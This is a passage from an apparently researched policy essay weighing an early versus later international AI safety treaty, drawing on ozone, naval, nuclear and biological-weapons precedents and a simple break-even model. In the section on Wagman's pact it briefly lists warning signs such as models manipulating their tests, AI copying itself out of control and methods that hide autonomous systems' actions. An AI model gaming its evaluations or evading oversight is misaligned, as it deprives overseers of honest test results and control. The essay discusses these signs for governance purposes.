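The conditional AI safety treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed in March 2025 would let frontier development continue unless a model failed its audits. Government AI safety institutes would set and revise the compute threshold, which would not be fixed in the treaty text. Any developer above the threshold, civilian or military, would have to let public testers examine the inside of its models at intervals during training.

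Accredited private firms would audit the developer's security and its attitude to safety, as inspectors do at nuclear plants. Companies that rent out computing power would have to check who their customers are and report how much those customers use, much as banks do with suspicious clients. This proposal exempts nobody from the limits, whereas some earlier ones would have exempted an international laboratory.

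The treaty's effect depends on whether models must be proven safe or proven dangerous. The review that accompanies it describes both positions. Luca Righetti wants tests whose results would persuade any policymaker that a model is dangerous, such as a trial of whether untrained people could make a biological weapon with its help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to prove that a model is safe, though they admit nobody can fully do this yet. Scholefield and colleagues lean towards the second position, since the institutes must be convinced before work continues. Current tests cannot certify safety, so a strict institute could turn the conditional treaty into a near-ban, while a lenient one could approve almost everything.

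The institutes might also struggle to trust one another. Tests that need deep access to a model may be possible only in its home country, so other governments would have to accept the results. For example, the United States would have to rely on Chinese testers to decide whether a Chinese military model was safe. The proposal suggests that an international body carry out inspections to reduce suspicion, but the host state would still be responsible for stopping a dangerous project.

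Scholefield and colleagues also accept that the public and politicians may respond only to concrete harm. They therefore want companies to be required to report incidents now, so that evidence and support build up. Their view is close to that of the writers who expect a crisis to come first, but Scholefield and colleagues would rather not need one.

### Agreeing when to brake

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues for an agreement that would work without trust. She thinks the two governments should decide in advance when to brake AI development, and stop trying to negotiate how fast it may go. They disagree about privacy, censorship and military force, but neither gains if AI copies itself out of control or helps someone cause a biological catastrophe.

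Her pact would list early warning signs, including a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does on its own, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, a sharp advance in dangerous biological or cyber abilities, unusual jumps in chip use, and methods that make it harder for people to see what autonomous systems are doing. If the signs showed that a dangerous ability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, both sides would slow or pause specified work before reaching it.

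Wagman considers perfect verification impossible. Inspectors would only need to make detection likely enough, and the consequences of cheating serious enough, that each government does better by complying. She chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and has no founding treaty. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks then treat those countries as riskier. But it has never listed the United States or China, and an AI pact would have to work on both.

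The pact is less demanding than MIRI's treaty because nobody has to stop today. It also lets both sides keep racing until a sign appears, and by then the leader may be months from a decisive advantage. The pact may not require trust, but the signs would have to be clear enough for Washington and Beijing to draw the same conclusion from them. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR was very uncertain how to read the company's evidence on AI-led research, and an outside rival would know far less.

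### The calls for a ban in 2026

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Signatories ranged from Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice to Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon.

On 24 June 2026 the online magazine Persuasion published *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, a guest post by Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI. Miotti (2026) argues that governments can still monitor a ban because the chip supply chain is narrow and data centres are large, but that smaller and more efficient systems could make this impossible within a few years. He wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then form a group of countries that would use export controls,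 sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone who tried to build it.

In September, after the summer's break-ins, Miotti (2026) returned to the subject in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urging governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Both articles present the same campaigner's case, so they do not show that support had spread.

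Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, reached a similar position independently of any American plan. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, he urges Britain to prohibit superintelligence at home and then build a coalition for a global ban. He thinks every government should be able to agree, since no state benefits from a technology that nobody can control. That is true if everyone knows the technology is uncontrollable, but a government that expects its own engineers to control it may disagree.

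These articles do not specify exactly what a ban would forbid. A company could keep training larger models and deny, perhaps sincerely, that any of them was superintelligent. In 2023, Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed an answer, a cap of 10^21 operations that treaty members would review at least once a year. That cap is one-thousandth of MIRI's ceiling. No one can enforce a ban without limits like these, and the limits would affect companies that have no plan to build superintelligence.

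### Objections and replies

Secret projects are the most obvious threat to all these agreements. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 of these chips, assembled in one place, could complete a banned run in about three hours. The researchers argue that a run just above the ceiling would not be dangerous with 2025 methods, and that a large site needs visible power lines and many workers, some of whom would report it. But they concede that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a hidden project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

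Enforcing the agreement against a nuclear power is harder. The draft's examples of force include the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but neither country had nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues expect leaders who understand the danger to accept limited strikes as a last resort, and they argue that stating this openly makes deterrence clearer. However, if the US and Chinese governments both believed that superintelligence would kill everyone, neither would have much reason to cheat. The threat of strikes matters when one of them does not believe this, and that government would probably treat an attack on its data centres as an act of war, even if it had signed an agreement allowing one.

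Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation objects that a ban would concentrate power. As the Marketing AI Institute summarises his argument, nobody can prove that superintelligence is safe without building it, so a ban would eventually require an official place to build it. A group of governments, which already have armies and police, would then control the most powerful technology ever made. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse because it could leave that control with one to ten people at a private company, while a halt would give societies time to design better institutions.

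Their answer doesn't remove Ball's concern. The conditions they suggest for ending the halt include a globally monitored project to develop AI, much like the institution he fears. While the halt lasts, two governments would decide which research the rest of the world may do. The conditional treaty addresses this concern better because it creates no official developer and spreads decisions among national institutes.

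The MIRI draft would also give up more of AI's benefits than the other designs. Its defenders can point out that hospitals and businesses would keep today's models, that the technical body could exempt medical and other specialised systems from the ceiling, and that chip factories would stay open. Scher and colleagues still accept that their agreement would forgo useful abilities and hurt industry and financial markets, and they do not estimate the loss. They have considered a pause of about five years, which might remove much of the danger while giving up fewer benefits. They prefer to prepare for a longer one because leaders can end a halt early if the safety problems turn out to be easy, but may be unable to restart it once developers have gone further.

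## Whether past treaties waited for settled facts and shared interests

Critics who call an AI treaty premature often assume that governments must understand a danger before they can write rules for it, or that rivals must want the same thing before they will sign. The ozone agreements of the 1980s are strong evidence that governments need not wait for scientific proof. Past treaties give more support to the assumption about shared interests, because governments have seldom accepted a serious limit on something they still badly wanted. Several governments did, however, change their minds about ozone during the talks.

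### Ozone: controls before proof

By the 1970s manufacturers were using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans, insulation and electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that these gases rise into the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them apart and frees chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone, which shields living things from harmful ultraviolet light, but nobody had yet measured any damage to the ozone layer.

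Governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer on 22 March 1985, while the theory of ozone depletion was still unproven. Members of this framework convention agreed to cooperate on research, monitor the atmosphere and share information, but they did not have to cut production of any chemical, which disappointed many people, according to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*. William Waldegrave, a British minister, described the text to Parliament as a framework for "a range of possible measures" (Hansard, 1985). Two months after governments adopted the convention, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica was about 40 per cent lower than in the 1960s.

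The science was only a little firmer when negotiators met in Montreal in September 1987. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later described it to the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005). Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes. Computer models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing emissions, and the predictions changed whenever scientists refined the models. The few measurements of ultraviolet light at ground level showed a decrease. Most scientists regarded the Antarctic hole as an anomaly that might have natural causes.

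Governments did not share an interest in controls either. The European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union opposed them. Company executives sat on European delegations, and the Americans found an official European instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer. An Indian diplomat told Benedick that ozone was a rich man's problem. In the United States, a coalition of about 500 companies accepted the idea of international controls in September 1986, but DuPont, the largest producer, still told Congress in 1987 that the science was not conclusive, according to Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*.

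The Montreal Protocol nevertheless required richer countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999 and gave poorer countries ten extra years. Members had to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. They also had to report their production and trade figures every year, but no inspectors visited factories.

Proof came six months after the Montreal Protocol was signed. In March 1988 an international panel found that ozone had declined over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan between 1969 and 1986, and that CFCs were responsible for the Antarctic ozone hole. Earlier that month, DuPont's chairman had written to the Senate that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. Within three weeks of his letter, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

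The Montreal Protocol allowed for new evidence. A two-thirds majority of members could speed up the cuts in any listed chemical, and the new schedule bound every member without further ratification. Adding a chemical took longer because countries had to ratify an amendment, but the list still grew from eight to more than 90. An AI treaty with a compute threshold would need a similar procedure. Governments have already accepted one in the Montreal Protocol, which the US Senate approved unanimously.

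Scientists can check compliance by sampling the air. Popular Science's *The ozone hole is both an environmental success story and an enduring threat* recounts how an observatory in Hawaii detected unexpected amounts of a banned gas, CFC-11, and how stations in Greenland, American Samoa and Antarctica confirmed the finding. Researchers traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there cracked down. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over the Antarctic. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, but NOAA (2026), an American agency, attributes its size to the weather and considers the long-term recovery on track.

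Kevin Frazier and others who want research first could also cite this case in support. In 1984 about 150 scientists from several countries began a joint study of the ozone layer, which produced a report of nearly 1,100 pages. Benedick calls an accepted body of data and analysis "the prerequisite for a political solution". The diplomats still did not know how bad the damage would be, but they were arguing about the same figures.

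The CFC negotiators also knew what to control. CFCs are specific chemicals, a few companies made most of the world's supply, and officials could count the tonnes leaving each factory. AI negotiators disagree about how dangerous future models will be, and the trouble with compute thresholds shows that they also lack a stable measure of what to limit.

Benedick's account gives some support to the fear that proof of danger from AI will come too late. Chlorine over Antarctica more than tripled from its natural concentration of 0.6 parts per billion with no visible effect on ozone, but when it passed about two parts per billion, it caused ozone to collapse suddenly. According to Benedick, American and Japanese satellites had missed the collapse because their computers automatically rejected readings so far below the models' predictions. This shows that a long period without harm can be poor evidence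 of safety, though it doesn't show that AI has a similar tipping point.

For technologies intended to cool the climate, Benedick (2011), in *Considerations on Governance for Climate Remediation Technologies*, preferred a council of about 25 governments that would agree on guidelines, rather than a universal treaty. He blamed years of fruitless climate conferences on the number of countries taking part, and recalled that the Montreal process had begun with about forty people.

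### A ban on weapons nobody had put in orbit

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Outer Space Treaty in January 1967, two and a half years before anyone walked on the Moon. The treaty bans placing nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, and building military bases on the Moon and other celestial bodies. Nobody knew then how armies or companies would use space.

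The superpowers did know that they could do without bombs in orbit. Each side's land-based missiles could reach the other's cities faster and more accurately, and the treaty let those missiles pass through space. It also allowed the spy satellites that both sides valued. An American nuclear test in space in 1962 had damaged several satellites, including American and British ones, so both superpowers had practical reasons to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit.

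The treaty provided for little inspection. Members may visit one another's stations on the Moon after giving notice, but nobody inspects satellites before launch. The Soviet Union soon tested a missile that entered orbit and came down before completing a full circuit, and the United States chose not to call this a violation. No country is known to have stationed a nuclear weapon in orbit. But the ban may face a harder test, because in 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, and Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban.

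Verity Harding, a former policy chief at Google DeepMind, believes that global norms for AI can still be written from scratch, as they could for space in the 1960s. In *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review of three books on technology and power, Chesterman thinks she exaggerates. The companies that build AI already have customers, investors and political influence, while nobody's income depended on putting bombs in orbit when the Outer Space Treaty was signed in 1967. The treaty is a better precedent for banning a use of AI that no government yet depends on, such as letting a model launch nuclear weapons, than for limiting products already on sale.

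### The Baruch Plan and the ban on biological weapons

Ignorance did not cause the failure of the Baruch Plan of 1946, the best-known failure of early arms control. After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, nobody doubted what an atomic bomb could do. That June, the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage uranium mines and all dangerous nuclear plants. The plan included inspectors and penalties that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

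The Soviet Union replied that the bombs should be destroyed first and that controls could follow. It was building its own bomb and distrusted a UN in which the United States could count on most of the votes. American leaders did not want to disarm on a promise alone. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet support. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

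The two governments disagreed about which country would be vulnerable in the meantime, and the United States and China would face a similar problem if they tried to agree on who should stop training first.

The Biological Weapons Convention looked easier, since President Richard Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers thought they had little military use for a country with nuclear weapons. Governments opened the convention for signature in April 1972, the year biologists first published a method for joining DNA from different organisms. Instead of listing specific germs, its drafters banned biological agents of any type or quantity that had no peaceful justification, so the ban still covers organisms that nobody could have made in 1972.

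The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. Members were to report and discuss their concerns, and could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Soviet Union ran a secret programme called Biopreparat from 1973 to 1991. The programme employed more than 50,000 people and stockpiled anthrax and smallpox, and some of its agents were ready for use in intercontinental missiles. An anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979, and the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the programme's true size from scientists who defected, the first of them in 1989.

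Members tried to strengthen the convention. They agreed in 1987 to exchange information about their laboratories and disease outbreaks, and in 1991 they asked experts to study verification. Negotiators eventually drafted an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials argued that a violator could still hide work in undeclared laboratories, and they worried that the protocol could expose companies' secrets.

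That rejection complicates the usual lesson. The convention failed to stop a determined violator, but the American objection implies that the proposed inspections might have missed one too. The weak agreement also did not become stricter over time, whereas the Vienna Convention did within thirty months. Ozone negotiators had an advantage because CFCs escape into air that any country can sample. A hidden laboratory leaves much less evidence, and a hidden data centre may too.

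### When costs changed governments' minds

Anton Leicht uses the Washington Naval Treaty to argue that interests must shift before rivals will accept a limit, and the details mostly support him. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning new battleships. Britain was deep in debt, Congress did not want to pay for the American programme, and Japan's navy took almost a third of the government's budget in 1921. The three powers signed the treaty with France and Italy in February 1922.

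The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty capped the total weight of each country's battleships, at 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 315,000 for Japan, and stopped nearly all new battleship construction for ten years. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model treaty against superintelligence, points out that it even listed the ships to be scrapped by name. Members told one another about new ships but did not inspect them. Large-scale cheating would still have been hard to hide, because a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreign diplomats could watch.

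The negotiators understood battleships well but knew much less about aircraft. They limited aircraft carriers too, but let each of the larger navies convert unfinished warships into carriers. Both of Japan's conversions later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. Navies also turned to building heavy cruisers, some above the agreed weight. A shift in interests had made the treaty possible, but interests shifted again when Japan's military leaders decided they wanted parity. Japan withdrew, and the battleship limits expired at the end of 1936.

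The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 followed a similar course. An Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear work in 2002, inspectors confirmed that the country had broken its obligations, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. Tighter American and European sanctions in 2012 roughly halved Iran's oil exports. Iranians elected a president who promised relief from sanctions, and the United States dropped its demand that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether. Iran then agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China on a set of political commitments, which no government signed.

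Under the deal, Iran shipped out about 98 per cent of its enriched uranium and removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored Iran's plants closely and repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying. The United States withdrew anyway in 2018. The Trump administration objected that the deal left out Iran's missiles and its role in regional conflicts, and critics said that Iran might still be able to cheat. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019, and in September 2025 the UN sanctions came back into force.

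The deal's inspectors did their job, but a change of president in the country that had led the negotiations was enough to undo their work. This is some evidence against the view that AI diplomacy mainly lacks verification.

### The nuclear sequence

After the Baruch Plan failed, governments dealt with nuclear weapons piece by piece. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the "Atoms for Peace" programme to the UN. Chesterman describes it as a reversal of the earlier idea that an international body would keep nuclear materials and expertise to itself. Countries would instead receive help with peaceful uses in exchange for a promise not to seek the bomb.

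Governments approved the IAEA's statute in October 1956. They could agree because the agency would benefit most of them and would not restrict the superpowers' weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force from 1970, gave the agency its main inspection work. By then the United States and the Soviet Union shared a strong interest in keeping other countries from getting the bomb, and many of those countries feared their neighbours more than they wanted weapons of their own. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built bombs, and North Korea left. Still, there are nine nuclear powers today, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President John Kennedy had feared there might be by the 1970s.

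The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in July 1991, after nine years of intermittent talks and the same change in Soviet policy that had made limits on tanks possible. It allowed each country 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Inspectors could make routine and short-notice visits and keep a permanent watch outside certain factories, while satellites monitored the rest.

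A later treaty, New START, continued inspections with less intrusive methods. Russia stopped allowing them in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would stay within the limits, but neither could verify the other's compliance as well as before. The treaty expired in February 2026.

Defenders of gradual AI diplomacy can point out that each nuclear agreement needed only the common interest available at the time. But 35 years passed between the agency's statute and START, and in that time the two superpowers' arsenals grew from about 4,000 warheads to a peak of more than 60,000. Sharing peaceful technology also helped India carry out its first nuclear explosion, in 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

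### What the 2024 study concludes for AI

Wasil and colleagues drew lessons for AI from the IAEA, the START treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention, the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group that coordinates export controls.

They conclude that any international AI agreement will probably need effective verification as its foundation. Their main evidence is the contrast between the biological convention, which has no inspectors, and the nuclear and chemical agreements, which do. They expect governments that see a greater danger to tolerate more intrusive checks. An AI body would also need technical staff able to notice when new methods had made its rules obsolete, and they suggest that these people may be easier to recruit if the body does something more inspiring than policing.

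The study finds that the Wassenaar group's consensus rule is a weakness, because it has let Russia block updates to the group's export lists since invading Ukraine. A treaty between two countries avoids that kind of deadlock but can collapse when relations between the countries break down. The IAEA reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the study suggests giving the leading AI countries permanent seats or extra votes in a broad agreement. It also recommends sharing AI's benefits with members to give them a reason to join and stay.

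Enforcement is the weakest point in the agreements studied. Inspectors found that Syria had continued to use chemical weapons after joining the ban in 2013. Members suspended some of its rights in 2021, but Russia protected it in the Security Council. The IAEA likewise depends on the Council to punish violations. If an AI agency also reported to the Council, the United States and China could each veto action against themselves.

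The study does not test whether any of these agreements came too early. It compares five surviving institutions and leaves out failed attempts such as Baruch's, so it is more useful for deciding how to design an AI treaty than when to negotiate one.

### The cases side by side

| Agreement | What governments knew | Interests | Checks | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naval treaty, 1922 | Battleships well, aircraft poorly | Costs favoured a limit | Notice of new ships | Japan left at the end of 1936 |
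| Baruch Plan, 1946 | The bomb's power beyond doubt | Opposed on who would disarm first | Inspectors proposed | Never adopted; Soviet bomb in 1949 |
| IAEA statute, 1956 | Peaceful uses promising but new | Most countries expected benefits | Inspection of some materials | Agency later policed the 1970 treaty |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Future uses of space unknown | Neither superpower needed bombs in orbit | Visits to Moon stations only | No known nuclear weapon in orbit |
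| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | Danger well understood | Superpowers agreed on stopping the spread | IAEA inspectors | Nine nuclear powers today |
| Biological weapons ban, 1972 | Genetic engineering just beginning | Seemed shared, but the Soviet Union cheated | None | Secret programme until 1991 |
| Vienna Convention, 1985 | Ozone loss an unproven theory | Enough for research only | Shared monitoring | Controls followed in 1987 |
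| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Antarctic hole seen, cause disputed | Opposed at first, closer by signing | Reports, and sampling of the air | Ozone layer recovering |
| START, 1991 | Danger well understood | Soviet policy had changed | Inspectors and satellites | Large cuts; successor lapsed in 2026 |
| Iran deal, 2015 | Secret work exposed | Sanctions made a deal attractive | Close IAEA monitoring | United States left in 2018 |

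Governments signed at least three of these agreements with large gaps in their knowledge, so unsettled facts cannot be a general reason to wait. The Baruch Plan also supports this conclusion, because it failed despite excellent knowledge of the danger. The agreements that handled uncertainty best either banned a purpose, as the Biological Weapons Convention does, or let members easily revise the limits, as the Montreal Protocol did.

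The evidence on interests needs more caution because the reasoning can be circular. If historians infer shared interests from the fact that governments signed, no treaty could count against the claim that shared interests come first. The fair test is what governments wanted before the talks. Naval budgets and Iranian oil exports had changed minds before the negotiators met, as Leicht would expect. In the ozone case, however, formal talks opened in December 1986 between governments whose positions seemed irreconcilable to Benedick, and they signed nine months later. Negotiation can therefore bring interests together, at least when the cost of agreeing is moderate.

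The ten agreements in the table are a small, non-random sample. Writers on AI choose famous treaties, often because they suit the writer's argument, and histories rarely mention proposals that died before anyone drafted a text. The share of successes in the table is therefore not a reliable estimate of the odds for an AI treaty.

### How AI differs from ships, gases and bombs

Chesterman thinks the nuclear comparison has clear limits. Nuclear energy involves a well-defined set of techniques and specific materials, while "AI" covers many activities that are hard to contain. International organisations are also poorly suited to dealing directly with the private companies that build AI. He adds that governments in the 1950s had recent memories of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas AI had produced no comparable evidence of harm. He wrote this before the break-ins of summer 2026, which made the danger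 more concrete but killed nobody.

AI's commercial value is probably the largest difference between an AI treaty and the weapons treaties, since nobody sold battleships or anthrax to the public. The Montreal Protocol on ozone is a closer precedent, because CFCs supported billions of dollars of investment and hundreds of thousands of jobs. It succeeded partly because it made it clear to companies that the market for substitutes would grow. Requiring safety testing might similarly create a market for testers and safer models. But there would be no substitute for superintelligence if it were banned, and far more money is at stake than there was with CFCs.

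AI also changes faster than the subject of any earlier treaty. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it would fall about fourfold during talks as short as Montreal's and ten-million-fold over the nine years START took. The trend can't be relied on to last that long, but even two or three years of it would leave negotiators with limits designed for an earlier generation of models. The closest precedent for keeping limits up to date is Montreal's adjustment procedure, but its members had years between revisions.

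Training a frontier model still takes thousands of specialised chips from a few factories, so a limit on training somewhat resembles the limits on battleships and CFCs. But once a developer has trained a model, anyone who obtains the file can copy it at almost no cost. The navies of 1922 could scrap a ship, and the ozone layer slowly recovers when factories stop making CFCs, but governments have no comparable way to recall a dangerous model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

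## The cost of waiting against the cost of acting too early

A government has to decide whether to negotiate an AI treaty before it knows how dangerous AI will become or how well a treaty would work. *Metis AI* (2026) summarises two classic results from economics on this kind of choice. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that postponing an irreversible decision has value because better information may arrive. In 1994, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compared making an irreversible commitment to exercising a financial option, which its owner can do only once.

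Both sides of the treaty dispute can use this reasoning. Critics fear that governments will commit themselves to bad rules, while supporters fear a catastrophe that leaves no choices to make. A treaty is easier to undo than a catastrophe. For example, the United States withdrew in 2019 from the 1987 ban on American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, even though the ban had no end date. But undoing a treaty can take years and damage later efforts.

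Climate economists have a similar argument about when to cut emissions. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be the best choice if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better if learning is slow and a tipping point may be near. People who disagree about the timing of an AI treaty often disagree about which of these situations AI resembles.

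### What an early treaty could cost

Rules can stay in force after the knowledge they were based on is out of date. The Montreal Protocol encouraged manufacturers to replace CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases, and governments did not agree to phase them down until 2016. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, use this case to criticise scattered environmental agreements, but the case also shows how a successful treaty can create a new problem. They warn that central institutions adapt slowly, and that an institution can block better efforts if it survives without achieving much.

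A treaty would also delay some of AI's benefits. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, modelled the trade-off for a single regulated company whose full-speed development carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The company instead puts all its computing power into safety research for a time, then resumes development at the original pace. This cuts the risk to 8 per cent, but customers lose all the value of the company's services for two years and 13 per cent of their value over five. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes in the central case, the version of the plan with the smallest loss reduces that value by only 4.1 per cent over five years. Gan took the main inputs from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the percentages are illustrative. A worldwide halt lasting decades would cause far greater losses.

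Countries that cheat may gain from a treaty with weak inspections, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme. An agreement can also preserve the power of whoever leads when governments sign it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it had tested a weapon by the end of 1966, and India has always refused to join because it considers the treaty discriminatory. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, favour an eventual halt to frontier AI but still see a moderate risk that it would lock in harmful values or conditions. They rate the risk of lock-in higher if a US government project races for dominance instead.

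Finally, a failed treaty might discredit later ones. Cihon and colleagues fear that the public failure of a major AI institution could "strangle subsequent, more well-conceived proposals in the crib". History is mixed. After the United States rejected the inspection protocol for biological weapons in 2001, governments never agreed on another. But when the Vienna talks on troop cuts ended without a result in February 1989, new talks opened the following month and produced limits on tanks.

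### What delay could cost

Governments have usually regulated terrible weapons after seeing what they did. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that armies first used chemical weapons on a large scale in 1915, ten years before a ban on their use and 78 years before a comprehensive treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima. Supporters of an immediate agreement doubt that superintelligence would give governments the same chance to learn.

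Negotiations can also get harder as more countries acquire a stake. Cihon and colleagues compare two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. The comparison is a little unfair because the later round also covered services and intellectual property, but those subjects had entered the talks partly because trade had become more important. Today, most of the leading AI developers are in only two countries. Each year of delay gives other countries time to build their own industries, and it gives anyone planning a secret project time to collect unregistered chips.

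Delay doesn't guarantee better rules. IFP warns that if serious harm comes first, public pressure could lead to badly reasoned or even draconian measures. Its example is a recently proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow AI research but also prevent people from using the computing power to solve other problems. A treaty written in a panic could have many of the faults that critics expect of a premature one.

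### A worked illustration

A simple model can show how much better a later treaty would have to be to justify the wait. Suppose that each year AI carries the same risk, h, of causing a catastrophe that ends any chance of a later agreement, and that governments look N years ahead. Their chance of getting a treaty that removes all the remaining risk is q1 if they act now and q2 if they wait T years. Both q1 and q2 combine the chance that governments agree with the chance that their agreement works.

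Without a treaty, the probability of catastrophe within N years is 1 − (1 − h)^N. Acting now therefore reduces the probability by:

q1[1 − (1 − h)^N]

A later treaty cannot prevent a catastrophe during the first T years, so waiting reduces it by:

q2[(1 − h)^T − (1 − h)^N]

Dividing one bracket by the other gives the break-even ratio. The table shows how many times larger q2 must be than q1 for waiting to be better over 20 years.

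| Yearly risk | Wait of 2 years | Wait of 5 years | Wait of 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 1.12 | 1.35 | 2.05 |
| 3% | 1.15 | 1.45 | 2.36 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 1.87 | 3.87 |
| 30% | 2.04 | 5.97 | 36.4 |

Suppose an early treaty has a 30 per cent chance of success, and five years of research would raise this to 50 per cent. If the yearly risk of catastrophe is 3 per cent, waiting is slightly better, because it reduces the probability of catastrophe by 15.7 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for acting now. If the yearly risk is 10 per cent, acting now is better, with a reduction of 26.4 points compared with 23.4 for waiting.

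The ratio is also limited because no treaty can have more than a 100 per cent chance of success. If the yearly risk is 10 per cent, an early treaty with more than a 53 per cent chance of success is better than any treaty five years later, even one that is certain to succeed.

The same reasoning can be applied one year at a time. In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) derive a general rule for choosing between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, which is to wait as long as the reward grows faster than the discount rate, including the risk of losing the reward. In this model, one more year of preparation has to raise a 30 per cent chance of success to at least 32.1 per cent if the yearly risk is 3 per cent, and to 33.9 per cent if the risk is 10 per cent. A critic who wants to wait should be able to name the work that would produce this improvement. If governments do nothing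 with the time, or hidden chips accumulate faster than inspectors improve, q2 may be no higher than q1.

### What the model leaves out

The model's largest omission is probably the chance of a second attempt. It treats acting now and acting later as alternatives, but governments whose first treaty fails can usually try again. In the example with a 3 per cent yearly risk, if everyone knows within five years that the early treaty has failed, waiting is the better choice only if that failure would cut the chance of a successful later treaty from 50 per cent to below 9 per cent. This weakens the case for waiting considerably, unless an early failure really would discredit later attempts that badly.

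The chance to try again also changes what follows from Leicht's argument. If he is right that a treaty has almost no chance before a crisis, q1 is tiny and the ratio strongly favours a later agreement. But an early attempt would then take little more than diplomats' time and some goodwill.

The yearly risk is also unlikely to stay constant. If it is 1 per cent for five years and 5 per cent for the next fifteen, the break-even ratio for a five-year wait falls to 1.10, so even a small improvement justifies waiting. If it is 5 per cent for the first five years and 1 per cent for the next fifteen, the ratio rises to 3.09. Governments therefore need to know when the danger will arrive as well as how large it is.

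The benefits lost by restricting AI sooner are a reason to wait. If the yearly risk is 3 per cent, and an early treaty and a later one each have a 30 per cent chance of success, acting five years earlier reduces the probability of catastrophe by a further 4.2 percentage points. Someone who valued five years of unrestricted AI progress more than that reduction would still choose to wait. Most people would probably want very large benefits before accepting a 4 per cent chance of losing everything, but that is a judgment about values.

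A treaty on training would not remove all the risk, although the model assumes it would. Gan distinguishes the danger of developing a stronger AI model from the danger of operating existing ones, and a pause stops only the first. If governments wait five years, the AI models in use when they sign will be more capable and perhaps more dangerous. That lowers q2 and favours acting early.

An early treaty might also collapse after ten years and be gone when the danger was greatest, so a short-lived treaty favours waiting if most of the risk comes late. A treaty could even increase the risk by driving development into secret military projects, but the model does not allow for a negative effect.

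### How much AI research AI already does

The most important evidence about the timing of the danger is how much AI contributes to its own development, because fully automating this work could leave little time for diplomacy.

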